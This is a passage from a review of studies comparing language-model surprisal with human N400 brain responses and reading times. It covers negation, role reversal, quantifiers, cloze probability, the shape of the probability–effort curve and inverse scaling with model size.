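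*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) enlarged the negation and role-reversal sets from 18 and 44 sentence pairs to 750 each, using GPT-3 to write new examples. The 22 models tested scored 20 to 57 per cent lower on the larger sets than on the originals. Yet BERT and a related model, ALBERT, were highly sensitive to negation, and Shivagunde and colleagues suggest that the small sets may have skewed earlier findings.

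Recent models still make mistakes with "not", at least when they answer questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it wrongly gave the same answer to the negated one 37 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it the first time.

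This is a failure of judgement even if "Madrid" produced a small N400, because answering a question calls for a considered response. But the questions have the same weakness as Fischler's sentences. Almost anything is not the capital of Spain, so there is little reason to ask what isn't, and a charitable reader might assume "not" was a mistake.

A model can fail on negation and still represent it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that models with publicly available weights contain components that process negation correctly, but attention in the late layers then promotes simple shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. Disabling those attention modules greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation. Yoon and colleagues also found an internal signal for negation, which weakens the retrieval of the original answer and promotes another candidate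 of the same type, such as another city. If this suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer. They interpret this as different from how people handle negation, because people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude.

### Role reversal

BERT did not reproduce the N400 pattern on Chow's sentences. The order of the nouns hardly affected the N400 to "served", but both versions of BERT usually gave the verb a higher probability when the order was appropriate. The direction of this effect is closer to people's judgement, though the differences were often small. "Served" was still the top prediction when the customer was serving the waitress, but its probability was 0.37 lower in the base version and 0.6 lower in the large one.

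In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) compared three changes that make a verb implausible: swapping the nouns, as in the waitress sentences; replacing a noun, as in the hiring sentences; and changing the verb's ending, as when "The hearty meal was devoured" becomes "The hearty meal was devouring". In people, only replacing a noun has a clear early effect on the N400. Lee and colleagues measured how much each change raised the verb's surprisal in three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

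In all the models, swapping the nouns had a smaller effect than replacing one. The smallest GPT-2 was not sensitive to swapping, which matches the N400 but not human judgement. Larger models distinguished the two orders better, so they were closer to human judgement and further from the N400. But changing the verb's ending had by far the largest effect in every model, so none matched the N400 on all three changes.

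Lee and colleagues conclude that people treat the two kinds of role error alike and the models do not, which suggests different mechanisms. This may be too strong, because swapping the nouns leaves the verb the same, while changing the verb's ending means comparing two different words. "Devoured" and "devouring" may be separate items in a model's vocabulary, as Lee and colleagues point out, and one can be much more frequent than the other after "meal was". For a reader, the two forms share most of their meaning. The difference between people and the models could therefore reflect how models store word forms as much as how they handle roles.

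Information about which noun was the subject was still available in the smallest GPT-2 when the roles were reversed. Lee and colleagues picked out the attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer) that most strongly linked the verb to its subject. In this head, about 0.53 of the verb's attention went to the subject and 0.19 to the object, whether the sentence was plausible or reversed. Because they chose the head for its attention to subjects, these figures don't show that the model used the information, and it evidently made little use of it when predicting the verb.

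Some newer models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with versions that described the same event in another construction ("The author was saved by the lawyer") or kept the construction but reversed the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). People's similarity ratings reflected who saved whom, whereas the overall similarity of the internal representations in four models with up to 8 billion parameters reflected the construction. Some attention heads captured the roles regardless of construction, so the models could extract this information, but it influenced their representations less than it influences people's judgements.

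### Words that are related but wrong

Language models agree most clearly with the N400 on related anomalies. In *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, Michaelov and Bergen (2022) ran the sentences from studies by Ito et al., DeLong et al. and Metusalem et al. through eight transformers. Four of these predict each word from the preceding text (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and XGLM), and four were trained to fill in masked words (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R). XGLM and XLM-R are multilingual. All eight models received only the text before the critical word.

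Related wrong words had significantly lower surprisal than unrelated ones in 23 of the 24 tests. The exception was BERT on DeLong's sentences, which showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.93). These results count as matches to the N400, not failures of understanding. Both "dirt" and "table" are absurd things for a cyclist to wear on his head, so it is not a mistake if a model gives one lower surprisal than the other.

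In their study of recurrent networks two years earlier, Michaelov and Bergen had suggested adding some looser spread of activation between related words. They now argue that related anomalies, at least, give no reason to assume a separate associative mechanism in people, because systems trained only to predict show the effect too. On this account, predicting "car" has the side effect of activating features it shares with "brakes". The argument shows that training on prediction is enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show how the models produce it. A transformer might well learn to raise the probability of any word related to the words before it, because that usually improves its predictions, and this would be an associative mechanism inside a predictive system.

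The same tendency does cause errors when the alternative is a possible event. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" with versions such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the medication". The first event is unlikely but possible, while the second is impossible. They tested 35 models trained only to predict text, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen, on 154 English pairs, and a subset of the models on 57 Mandarin pairs. A model scored a point when it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would earn 50 per cent.

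When the possible word was unrelated to the context and the impossible one was related, every model scored at or below 50 per cent in both languages. The Mandarin pairs include what amounts to a role reversal, in which a student baffles a maths problem. Models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated, like "stamp". Word frequency also influenced the scores, but relatedness still had an effect when Michaelov and colleagues controlled for frequency. Pythia models of any size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, never rose above chance on the first comparison at any stage of training, though performance on the other comparisons improved.

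This is a failure by the standard of plausibility, since people rate the impossible sentences as less plausible. It is less clear whether it matches the N400. The N400 experiments on related anomalies compared one wrong word with another, so they do not show that an impossible word can elicit a smaller N400 than a possible one.

### "Few" and the size of the model

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, gave Urbach and Kutas's full set of 960 sentences, including those with "few" and "rarely", to 22 transformers with 117 million to 175 billion parameters. They counted a model as correct if it found "nuts" more probable than "nails" after "Most squirrels gather", and "nails" more probable after "Few squirrels gather".

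Accuracy after "most" and similar expressions rose from 85.0 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 97.5 per cent in the largest GPT-3. After "few" and similar expressions it fell from 14.2 to 3.8 per cent, an example of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow. Because a sentence beginning "Few squirrels gather nuts" might continue sensibly, perhaps with "in the summer", Michaelov and Bergen repeated the test with a full stop after the final noun. Accuracy after "few" was still only 6.7 per cent in the largest GPT-3.

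The models' scores are very poor because, by people's judgement of plausibility, they put the two words in the wrong order after "few". People's N400s showed the same order, as they were also smaller for the typical word. Michaelov and Bergen argue that as models get larger, their predictions become more like those people make while reading, even where these conflict with considered judgement.

However, a model that ignored the quantifier would favour the same word after "most" and "few", so its two accuracies would add up to 100 per cent. For the smallest GPT-2 they add up to 99.2, and for the largest GPT-3 to 101.3. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the published probabilities and obtained almost identical curves when the quantifier was left out. The decline in accuracy after "few" therefore mostly reflects how well larger models have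 learned typical facts, such as that squirrels gather nuts.

Gupta proposed comparing the same word after the two quantifiers instead. "Nuts" should be less probable after "few" than after "most", and "nails" more probable. On this measure models improved with size, though the largest GPT-3 still reached a weak score of about 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Inverse scaling here therefore depends on the measure. This result is also closer to the human finding that "few" has some effect on the N400 without reversing the order of typical and atypical words. All 22 models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models handle "few".

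### Choosing between the N400 and judgement

Ettinger treats cloze probability as the best available standard for prediction in context, because people who complete a sentence without time pressure can use everything in it. Michaelov and Bergen reply that language models may be more likely to produce predictions like those behind the N400. In *Rarely a problem?* they also suggest that good scores on tasks based on human judgement may be a by-product of this resemblance, since judgement and the N400 usually agree.

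The role-reversal results count against this as a general rule, because the larger models moved towards human judgements. Models are trained only to predict what people wrote, not to match human judgements or the N400, and people mostly write things that are true, sensible and worth saying. A model's probabilities can therefore agree with human judgements when a construction is frequent, as natural negation is. When a construction is rare or pointless, the model has little to go on except which words tend to occur together, so its probabilities may resemble the N400 for reasons unrelated to how the brain works.

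A low surprisal for "bird" after "A robin is not a" is a success if the goal is to predict brain responses, but a failure if the goal is to get true sentences. A person whose N400 to "bird" is small will still reject the sentence a moment later, so a model that processes such sentences as people do must show both responses. One surprisal value cannot represent both. Researchers would have to take a second measurement from the same model, for example by asking it whether the sentence is true, and check that it gives both a low surprisal and the correct judgement on the same items.

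## Surprisal, human guesses and semantic similarity as predictors of the N400

In the story about the mountain biker, "dirt" has a lower surprisal than "table" and elicits a smaller N400. But "dirt" is also closer in meaning to the rest of the story, so the smaller N400 could reflect either prediction or similarity in meaning. To decide between them, researchers need to measure both and test which better accounts for the recorded voltages.

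### Prediction, similarity or both

The main support for the prediction account is the close relationship between the N400 and cloze probability. On the similarity account, readers do not predict, and a word is easier to process only if it is related to words they have already read. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov and colleagues describe a finding by Cyma Van Petten that fits the similarity account. "Stars" elicited a smaller N400 when "moon" came earlier in the sentence, even in the meaningless "When the moon is rusted, it is available to buy many stars". Readers seem unlikely to have predicted "stars" there.

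Similarity does not seem to fully explain the N400, however. Seana Coulson and colleagues showed people related pairs of words, such as "tin" and "aluminum", and unrelated ones, such as "tin" and "disposal". When the pairs appeared alone, the second word elicited a much smaller N400 if it was related to the first. The researchers then put the pairs into sentences, some of which had absurd endings, such as one about a tin can going down "the garbage aluminum". A related word earlier in the sentence still reduced the N400 to an absurd ending, but only slightly. Whether the ending made sense had a far larger effect.

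Some researchers therefore think prediction and similarity both contribute to the N400. One proposal is that similarity always has an effect, while readers predict only when they are paying close attention or when their predictions often succeed. Another is that both processes run all the time in different parts of the brain. Stefan Frank and Roel Willems found in a brain-imaging study that similarity and predictability correlated with activity in different regions, but this kind of imaging is too slow to show whether both have an effect at 400 milliseconds.

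### Comparing predictors trial by trial

The regressions in this research predict the voltage on each trial, so they use differences between sentences that disappear in an average. A simple version is:

N400 = intercept + b × surprisal + participant + sentence + error

The slope b is the same for everyone. The participant and sentence terms allow for people whose N400s are generally large, and for sentences that elicit large N400s for reasons other than the predictor. A regression that combines a shared slope with terms like these is called a mixed-effects model. Without these terms, the regression would treat 100 trials from one person as if they came from 100 people and make the slope look more certain than it is.

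To compare surprisal with cloze probability, researchers fit one regression with each and compare them by Akaike's Information Criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of values the regression estimates and L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the data under the fitted regression. A lower AIC is better, and only differences between AICs are meaningful. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 2 or less means two regressions have similar support, and a difference of 4 or more is substantial. If the AICs differ by D, the regression with the lower AIC is e^(D/2) times as likely to be the best description of the data, or about 7 times as likely when D is 4.

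Researchers can also put surprisal and cloze probability into one regression and test whether it fits better than a regression with only one of them. The test statistic, χ², is twice the increase in ln L. The test is worth running in both directions. If adding surprisal improves a regression that already contains cloze probability, but adding cloze probability does not improve one that contains surprisal, then surprisal carries the useful information in cloze probability as well as some that cloze probability lacks.

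The predictors are correlated, because likely words also tend to be plausible and related to their context. Regression cannot determine which predictor explains the variance they share. A precise measure can also fit the data better than a noisy measure of the true cause. Even if N400 amplitude depended only on what people predict, a model's surprisal could fit it better than the guesses of 30 people by estimating those predictions with less error.

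Surprisal may also reflect how similar a word is in meaning to its context. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, compared GPT-2 with the larger of the two LSTMs from the study of eleven N400 experiments. GPT-2's surprisal fit the N400s of 44 readers better than the LSTM's did, and it correlated more strongly with similarity (r = −0.48, against −0.20 for the LSTM). This overlap may be the reason if similarity adds nothing to a regression that already contains GPT-2's surprisal.

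### Models against the guesses of 30 people

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, tried to give human guesses an advantage as predictors of the N400. They used Mante Nieuwland and colleagues' recordings from 334 people at nine British laboratories, made in an experiment designed to study cloze probability. The cloze values came from thirty people completing each sentence. Michaelov and colleagues left out words that nobody had guessed, because cloze probability cannot explain differences among them. They also left out words missing from any model's vocabulary. This left 15,551 trials on 94 sentences, with an average cloze probability of 0.63.

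Michaelov and colleagues tested the two LSTMs and six transformers. Every model, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, received only the words before the critical noun. Since surprisal is a logarithm, they also took the negative logarithm of cloze probability, called cloze surprisal. It fit slightly better than cloze probability, by 1.5 AIC points, so they used it for the comparison below. The AIC differences for the last four models follow from the published test statistics.

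| Model | AIC relative to cloze surprisal (negative is better) | Does the model improve on cloze? | Does cloze improve on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −11.4 | Yes (p = 0.004) | No (p = 1) |
| RoBERTa | −8.4 | Yes (p = 0.005) | No (p = 0.380) |
| ALBERT | −6.5 | Yes (p = 0.026) | No (p = 0.820) |
| BERT | −1.4 | Yes (p = 0.015) | Yes (p = 0.027) |
| GPT-2 | +3.1 | No (p = 0.142) | Yes (p = 0.028) |
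| Transformer-XL | +10.2 | No (p = 0.424) | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Larger LSTM | +12.1 | No (p = 0.260) | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Smaller LSTM | +23.0 | No (p = 1) | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Surprisal from GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT predicted the N400 better than human guesses did on every test. The regression with GPT-3's surprisal was about 300 times as likely as the one with cloze surprisal to be the best description of the data. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 fits better, but its advantage could be small, because even a small advantage produces a large ratio over thousands of trials. The guesses of 30 people did at least as well as surprisal from GPT-2, which had learned from about 8 billion words.

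### Why a model can beat human guesses

A sample of 30 people gives only a rough estimate of a word's cloze probability, even when the word is easy to guess. If 63 per cent of all readers would supply the word, the standard error of the estimate is about 9 percentage points.

The problem is much worse for rare words. Suppose that 1 person in 100 would complete a sentence with one word and 1 person in 1,000 with another, so that the words' true surprisals are 6.64 and 9.97 bits. If 40 people complete the sentence, the chance that nobody gives either word is 0.989⁴⁰, or 0.64. So in nearly two thirds of such experiments both words would have a cloze probability of zero, although one is ten times as likely as the other. If one person did give the rarer word, its cloze probability would be 0.025, which is 25 times too high.

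Zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to assign such words a small probability to calculate their cloze surprisal. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) adds 1 to the number of people who gave the word and divides by the number of respondents plus a constant, set to 200. With 40 respondents, both rare words get a probability of 1/240 and a surprisal of 7.91 bits, so the difference between them is still lost.

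In one of Ito and colleagues' sentences, Jack studied medicine and now works as a "doctor", "patient" or "tenant". Nobody gave "patient" or "tenant" in the cloze task, yet "patient" elicits a smaller N400 than "tenant". Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that "patient" is more predictable, rather than its similarity to "doctor", and that the cloze task cannot detect this difference in predictability. People also give only one answer in the task and have time to think about it, whereas the N400 may depend on many weak expectations that form within a fraction of a second.

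Nair and Oh tested why models do better, though with reading times, not N400s. They used three collections of English reading data, with roughly 40 to 90 human completions per word. Surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 predicted all four eye-tracking measures better than cloze surprisal did. The two predictors did not differ reliably on the two measures from self-paced reading, where people press a key to see each word.

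They then removed possible advantages from GPT-2 one at a time. To match the coarseness of the cloze task, they drew as many words from GPT-2 as there were human respondents and calculated probabilities from the counts. In another version, they grouped words with similar meanings and gave each word the total probability of its group, so that "couch" and "sofa" could count as equally likely. In a third, they kept GPT-2's separate probabilities only for common words and gave all rare ones the same tiny probability.

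Each change made the fit to reading times significantly worse. With the coarser probabilities, GPT-2 no longer beat human guesses, and in one of the eye-tracking collections the human guesses explained differences in reading times that GPT-2 did not. Much of a model's advantage may therefore come from its finer-grained probabilities, in which case cloze values from many more people would also predict reading times better. The effect of grouping similar words is harder to interpret. Nair and Oh leave open whether readers' own predictions distinguish between "couch" and "sofa" or GPT-2's probabilities reflect some other property that affects reading.

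Their explanation could well apply to the 334 readers, but reading times and N400s can respond differently to the same words. Sampling 30 words per sentence from GPT-3 and using the counts to predict the readers' N400s would test the explanation directly. None of the words in the 94 sentences had a cloze probability of zero, so any loss of fit would come mainly from random error in the counts.

### GPT-3 against measures of similarity

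*So Cloze yet so Far* compared two measures of prediction. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov and colleagues added semantic similarity and used sentences designed to produce three different N400 effects. Fifty people read sentences based on 125 beginnings, each with four possible endings. At least 35 other people had completed each beginning, and at least 30 had rated each sentence from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible).

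| Ending | "It's hard to admit when one is …" | Average cloze probability | Average rating | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | wrong | 49.8% | 1.4 | Smallest |
| Related to the best | incorrect | 2.3% | 1.5 | Almost as small |
| Unrelated to the best | lonely | 2.3% | 1.5 | Larger |
| Implausible | screened | 0% | 4.3 | Largest |

The similarity measures came from GloVe and fastText, two systems that represent each word as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, based on the words that occur near it in a very large body of text. Michaelov and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words before the ending and compared the average, a, with the vector of the ending, b:

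cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers also calculated the similarity between each ending and the best ending for the same sentence.

Each measure predicted the N400 on its own, and GPT-3's surprisal did so best (χ² = 126.6), followed by plausibility ratings (114.5), FastText similarity (49.1), cloze probability (31.6) and GloVe similarity (30.6). GPT-3's surprisal also predicted the N400 better than cloze probability combined with either similarity measure, and adding either similarity measure to GPT-3's surprisal made almost no difference (χ² = 0.4). Without the GPT-3 results, the data would support the view that prediction and similarity both matter, because combining cloze probability with either similarity measure gave a better fit than using either one alone.

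Surprisal also accounted for the effect of plausibility. Adding plausibility ratings greatly improved a regression with cloze probability and fastText similarity (χ² = 60.0), but not one with GPT-3's surprisal (χ² = 1.9, p = 0.715). On this evidence, implausible words elicit larger N400s because they are less predictable than plausible words that people also rarely guess.

The result for related endings is less clear. Similarity to the best ending improved the regression with GPT-3's surprisal only slightly (χ² of 4.0 with GloVe and 4.3 with fastText). Both improvements were significant before correction for the number of tests (p = 0.044 and 0.039) but not after (p = 0.192 and 0.175). A real effect may remain, since people's N400s to "incorrect" were almost as small as those to "wrong", while surprisal predicted a larger gap.

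Michaelov and colleagues conclude that predictability is probably enough to explain all three effects. But the comparison put similarity at a disadvantage, because GPT-3 takes word order and grammar into account, while an average of word vectors stays the same if the words are shuffled. A better measure of similarity might have done better. GPT-3's surprisal also correlated with fastText similarity at −0.61, so the regression shows only that these two measures of similarity add nothing to GPT-3's surprisal, not that the brain makes no use of similarity.

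### Probability or its logarithm

N400 amplitude could follow a word's probability or the logarithm of that probability, and the two possibilities lead to very different predictions about improbable words. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 is about 44 times as large as a fall from 0.01 to 0.001. In surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability, the first change is 0.85 bits and the second is 3.32 bits.

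Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg argue for a straight-line relationship with probability. On their account, context activates each word in proportion to its probability, and the effort left when the word arrives is what remains to be activated, so it is proportional to 1 − p. They found such a relationship in reading times and in the time people took to name pictures, as Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021) note in *Is the relationship between word probability and processing difficulty linear or logarithmic?*

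A logarithm could arise in at least two ways. First, the effort might lie in updating expectations. Before the word appears, the reader has a probability for every possible word. Afterwards, the actual word has a probability of 1 and every other word 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, is then −log p, where p is the earlier probability of the actual word.

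Jakub Szewczyk and Kara Federmeier suggest instead that a word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its many features of meaning, each of which adds its own effort. Suppose a word with probability p has k equally probable features. Each feature then has probability p^(1/k), and suppose it requires effort of 1 minus that probability. The total effort is k(1 − p^(1/k)), which approaches −ln p as k grows, so an effect that is linear for each feature becomes logarithmic for the whole word. For a word with a probability of 0.01, the total is 0.99 with one feature, 3.69 with 10 and 4.50 with 100, and the limit is 4.61.

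*The more human-like the language model, the more surprisal is the best predictor* (2022) compared surprisal and probability as predictors of the N400, using 43 transformers. Surprisal did better than probability for OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, the two models that predicted the N400 best. Across all the models, surprisal's advantage was larger in those whose predictions matched the N400 better. This supports a logarithmic relationship between probability and the N400, because models that fit poorly provide less evidence about that relationship.

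Michaelov and Bergen (2024), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, tested 37 transformers on six sets of N400 data, one from the 334 readers and the others from groups of 16 to 32. Surprisal again fit better than probability in all six, by between 6 and 52 AIC points on average. But they also raised surprisal to various powers, and a power of 0.6 worked best overall. With this power, an increase from 1 bit to 2 raises the predicted response by 0.52 units, while an increase from 10 bits to 11 raises it by only 0.23. This suggests that the N400 would respond more to differences among unlikely words than probability implies, but less than surprisal implies.

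This curve fit substantially better than ordinary surprisal in three datasets and substantially worse in the large one, with no clear difference in the other two. No existing theory had predicted the curve. A combination of probability and surprisal explained almost the same variation, which is consistent with Szewczyk and Federmeier's proposal that the N400 reflects two processes, prediction of particular words and overlap in meaning.

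Michaelov and Bergen tried to separate these explanations by comparing the measures with cloze probability and contextual similarity. If the two-process proposal is right, a model's probability should follow human guesses more closely than surprisal does, and surprisal should follow similarity more closely than probability does. The first prediction held in 19 of 30 comparisons and the second in 28. However, surprisal raised to the power of 0.6 matched human guesses best in all 30. The relationship between the statistics of text and people's expectations may therefore be curved, and those expectations could then affect the N400 linearly.

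Reading times seem to follow a different curve from the N400. Cloze surprisal fit Nair and Oh's reading times much better than cloze probability did, contrary to Brothers and Kuperberg's result, and squared surprisal fit slightly better still. The relationship between probability and effort may therefore differ between measures.

### What a good fit shows about the brain

A predictor can be highly significant and still predict the wrong pattern. Michaelov and colleagues suggested in *Strong Prediction* that sentences with a related word in an unsuitable event would be a good test of whether predictability is enough to explain the N400. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, using three German experiments and three German models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

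In one experiment, people read that John entered a restaurant, left a restaurant or entered an apartment, and then opened "the menu". "Menu" is unexpected after John leaves the restaurant, but it elicited no larger N400 than after he entered it. The N400 was larger only after he entered the apartment. Krieger and colleagues used surprisal alone to predict the voltage for each reader, electrode and moment in time, and then averaged the predictions by condition. Surprisal from the largest model incorrectly predicted a larger N400 after John left the restaurant than after he entered it. Surprisal from the smallest model predicted no difference, apparently because it mostly reflected the association between "restaurant" and "menu".

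In another experiment, a story repeated the word "tourist" several times before a sentence in which someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The N400 did not differ between these versions, but surprisal from the two larger models again predicted a small difference. In the third experiment, both expectedness and association affected the N400, and the two larger models reproduced the overall pattern quite well. Ordinary regressions would have missed these failures, because surprisal significantly predicted the N400 in all three experiments, except for the smallest model in the "tourist" experiment.

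Krieger and colleagues argue that the P600 is a better measure than the N400 of how unexpected a word is, because association does not affect it. However, the models' surprisal did not consistently fit the P600. Krieger and colleagues describe surprisal as a mixture of expectation and simple association, especially in smaller models. If so, a close fit to the N400 could come partly from this mixture, and a model that estimated probabilities perfectly might fit some N400 experiments worse.

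GPT-3 learned only from text, so its better fit shows that the statistics of text contain much of the information needed to predict the N400 in these sentences. People may have acquired their expectations differently. Someone may expect "menu" after "restaurant" because they have eaten in restaurants, while a model learns the connection from text about restaurants. The N400 also responds to how well faces, gestures, pictures and everyday sounds fit their context, and GPT-3 was not trained on any of these.

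The fit also doesn't show that the brain calculates surprisal. Surprisal depends only on a word's probability, and very different processes can assign a word the same probability, as the grammars, n-gram models and neural networks of earlier studies show. Michaelov and colleagues take their results as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. They point out that training a model such as GPT-3 means reducing its average surprisal, so surprisal is the error it learns from. But a brain that formed similar expectations without calculating this error could produce the same regression results. Evidence about the process has to come from other sources, such as the internal activity of models or changes in people's N400s as they learn.

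## Larger models fit the N400 better and reading times worse

GPT-3's surprisal predicts the N400 better than surprisal from smaller and older models does. Researchers at first found the same pattern for other signs of effort in reading, such as how long people look at a word. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, a 2020 comparison of more than two dozen models, showed that those that predicted the next word better generally predicted reading times better too. From about 2022, however, studies of larger transformers showed the reverse. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, followed eight models through their training and found that the fit to reading times improved until the models had processed about 2 billion tokens, and then got worse.

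### The same models on both measures

In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) asked whether the N400 shows the same decline. They used Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens of English text and saved copies during training. Researchers can therefore study the effects of size and training separately, which they can't do by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 because those models differ in both.

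Michaelov and Bergen used language models at successive points in training to calculate surprisal for the words in nine N400 datasets and four reading-time datasets. The N400 datasets include recordings from 334 readers at British laboratories and 50 readers of sentences such as "It's hard to admit when one is wrong". The reading times come from eye tracking and self-paced reading. For each copy of each model, they used surprisal to predict the human data in a mixed-effects regression and recorded the AIC. They then tested how the AIC changed with training and model size.

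| Change in the models | Fit to the N400 | Fit to reading times |
|---|---|---|
| More training, up to 2 billion tokens | Poor throughout, no change | Better (χ² = 10.21, p = 0.030) |
| More training, after 2 billion tokens | Better (χ² = 24.02, p = 0.0001) | Worse (χ² = 10.19, p = 0.030) |
| Larger size, after 2 billion tokens | Better (χ² = 24.31, p < 0.0001) | Worse (χ² = 11.20, p = 0.025) |

Later training also improved the fit to the N400 more in larger models (χ² = 8.87, p = 0.044).

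Michaelov (2024), in *Understanding the role of statistics in the predictive processing of language*, gives results for each dataset from an earlier version of the study, which used seven Pythia models and two reading-time datasets. The fit to the N400 usually began to improve at about 1 billion training tokens and kept improving until the end of training, but in one N400 dataset the two largest models showed no reliable improvement after 2 billion tokens. In one of the reading-time datasets, the fully trained models did worse than untrained ones. Five of the nine N400 datasets use versions of the sentences from a single 2007 experiment, so the nine are not fully independent.

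### Surface statistics and meaning

Michaelov and Bergen explain the difference by what the models learn at each stage of training. The models improve most at simple next-word prediction over the first 2 billion tokens, and increasingly at producing coherent text after that. Reading times may therefore depend more on surface statistics, such as which words usually follow each other, and the N400 more on meaning.

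The evidence for the second half of this explanation is indirect. Michaelov compared each model's fit to the N400 with its scores on several standard tests. In one of them, LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read more than the final sentence. Models that did better on LAMBADA fit the N400 better, but so did models that did better on a grammar test or had lower perplexity, a measure of next-word prediction that rises with a model's average surprisal. For the 334 readers, the absolute rank correlation with fit was 0.91 for both LAMBADA and perplexity, and 0.82 for grammar. All these abilities improve together during training, so the correlations can't show which one matters for the N400.

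Jacobs and Grobol (2026) provide some support in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They found that larger models' predictions are closer in meaning to the words people supply in the cloze task and depend less on which words tend to occur together.

The first half of the explanation has more direct support. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, counted word sequences in six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens, and calculated surprisal from the counts. They compared it with reading times from eye tracking for 2,449 words in 55 short passages. Surprisal based on a word's frequency alone, or on just the word before it, generally correlated most strongly with reading times. Each further word of context lowered the correlation.

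Michaelov and Levy then followed the Pythia models through training. The models' surprisal correlated most strongly with first-pass reading time (the time readers spend on a word before first leaving it) at about the stage of training when it was most similar to surprisal based on only one preceding word. Its correlations with reading time and with this one-word surprisal rose and fell almost together (r = 0.993). They found much the same in two other families of models, and in data from 14 people who read a whole novel.

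A value of 0.993 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any property of the models that peaked at the same point in training would give a similar result. In one of the other families, word frequency did almost as well as surprisal based on one preceding word (0.980 against 0.986). The results from the word counts avoid this problem, but they are simple correlations and may partly reflect word length, since short words tend to be both frequent and quick to read.

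Michaelov and Levy also argue from timing. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the eyes need at least 110 milliseconds to prepare a movement. Michaelov and Levy estimate that readers start preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after first looking at the word before it, when the N400 to that earlier word is still under way. At that point readers may have recognized the earlier word but have had little time to work its meaning into the sentence. Michaelov and Levy accept that context beyond such short sequences can also affect reading.

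### Different measures or different texts

The N400 and reading-time datasets also differ in their texts and in which words were measured. Most reading-time data come from people reading stories or newspaper articles, with measurements on nearly every word. The N400 data come from people reading sentences that researchers wrote for experiments, with measurements on one critical word, usually a noun or verb. Michaelov acknowledges that these differences could explain the opposite trends.

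*Revenge of the Fallen* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) provides some evidence that larger models fit the N400 better and reading times worse. The study tested 14 models on six N400 datasets and six reading-time datasets. Larger models fit four of the N400 datasets significantly better and four of the reading-time datasets significantly worse. The one reading-time dataset with specially written sentences, collected from 216 people, showed a pattern like that of the N400 data. Models that were better at predicting the next word fit this dataset significantly better, though the effect of size alone was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

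One of the datasets that larger models fit worse comes from the Maze task, in which people work through a text by choosing between the correct next word and a wrong one. The task is much slower than ordinary reading, so people have more time to use the meaning of the sentence, but the text was natural. In these data, the direction of the trend therefore depends more on the kind of text than on the speed of the response. The same could be true of the N400. A 4-gram model fit the N400 best for Frank and colleagues' sentences from novels, although the networks they compared it with were tiny by current standards. Recording the N400 and reading times on the same sentences, some natural and some specially written, would help to show whether the kind of text explains why the two measures give different results.

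Models may also have seen natural texts in training, which would make their surprisal on those texts too low. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, found little overlap between five collections of reading-time texts and two large training datasets. Among models whose training text overlapped only minimally with the reading material, larger models still fit reading times worse.

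How well surprisal fits human data also depends on which layer of the model it comes from. Researchers normally calculate surprisal from a transformer's last layer, but they can also convert an earlier layer's output into word probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), surprisal from earlier layers fit first-pass and self-paced reading times better, while surprisal from later layers fit the N400 and the Maze task better. Large models may therefore fit reading times worse partly because researchers normally use the last layer.

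### Predicting words better than people can

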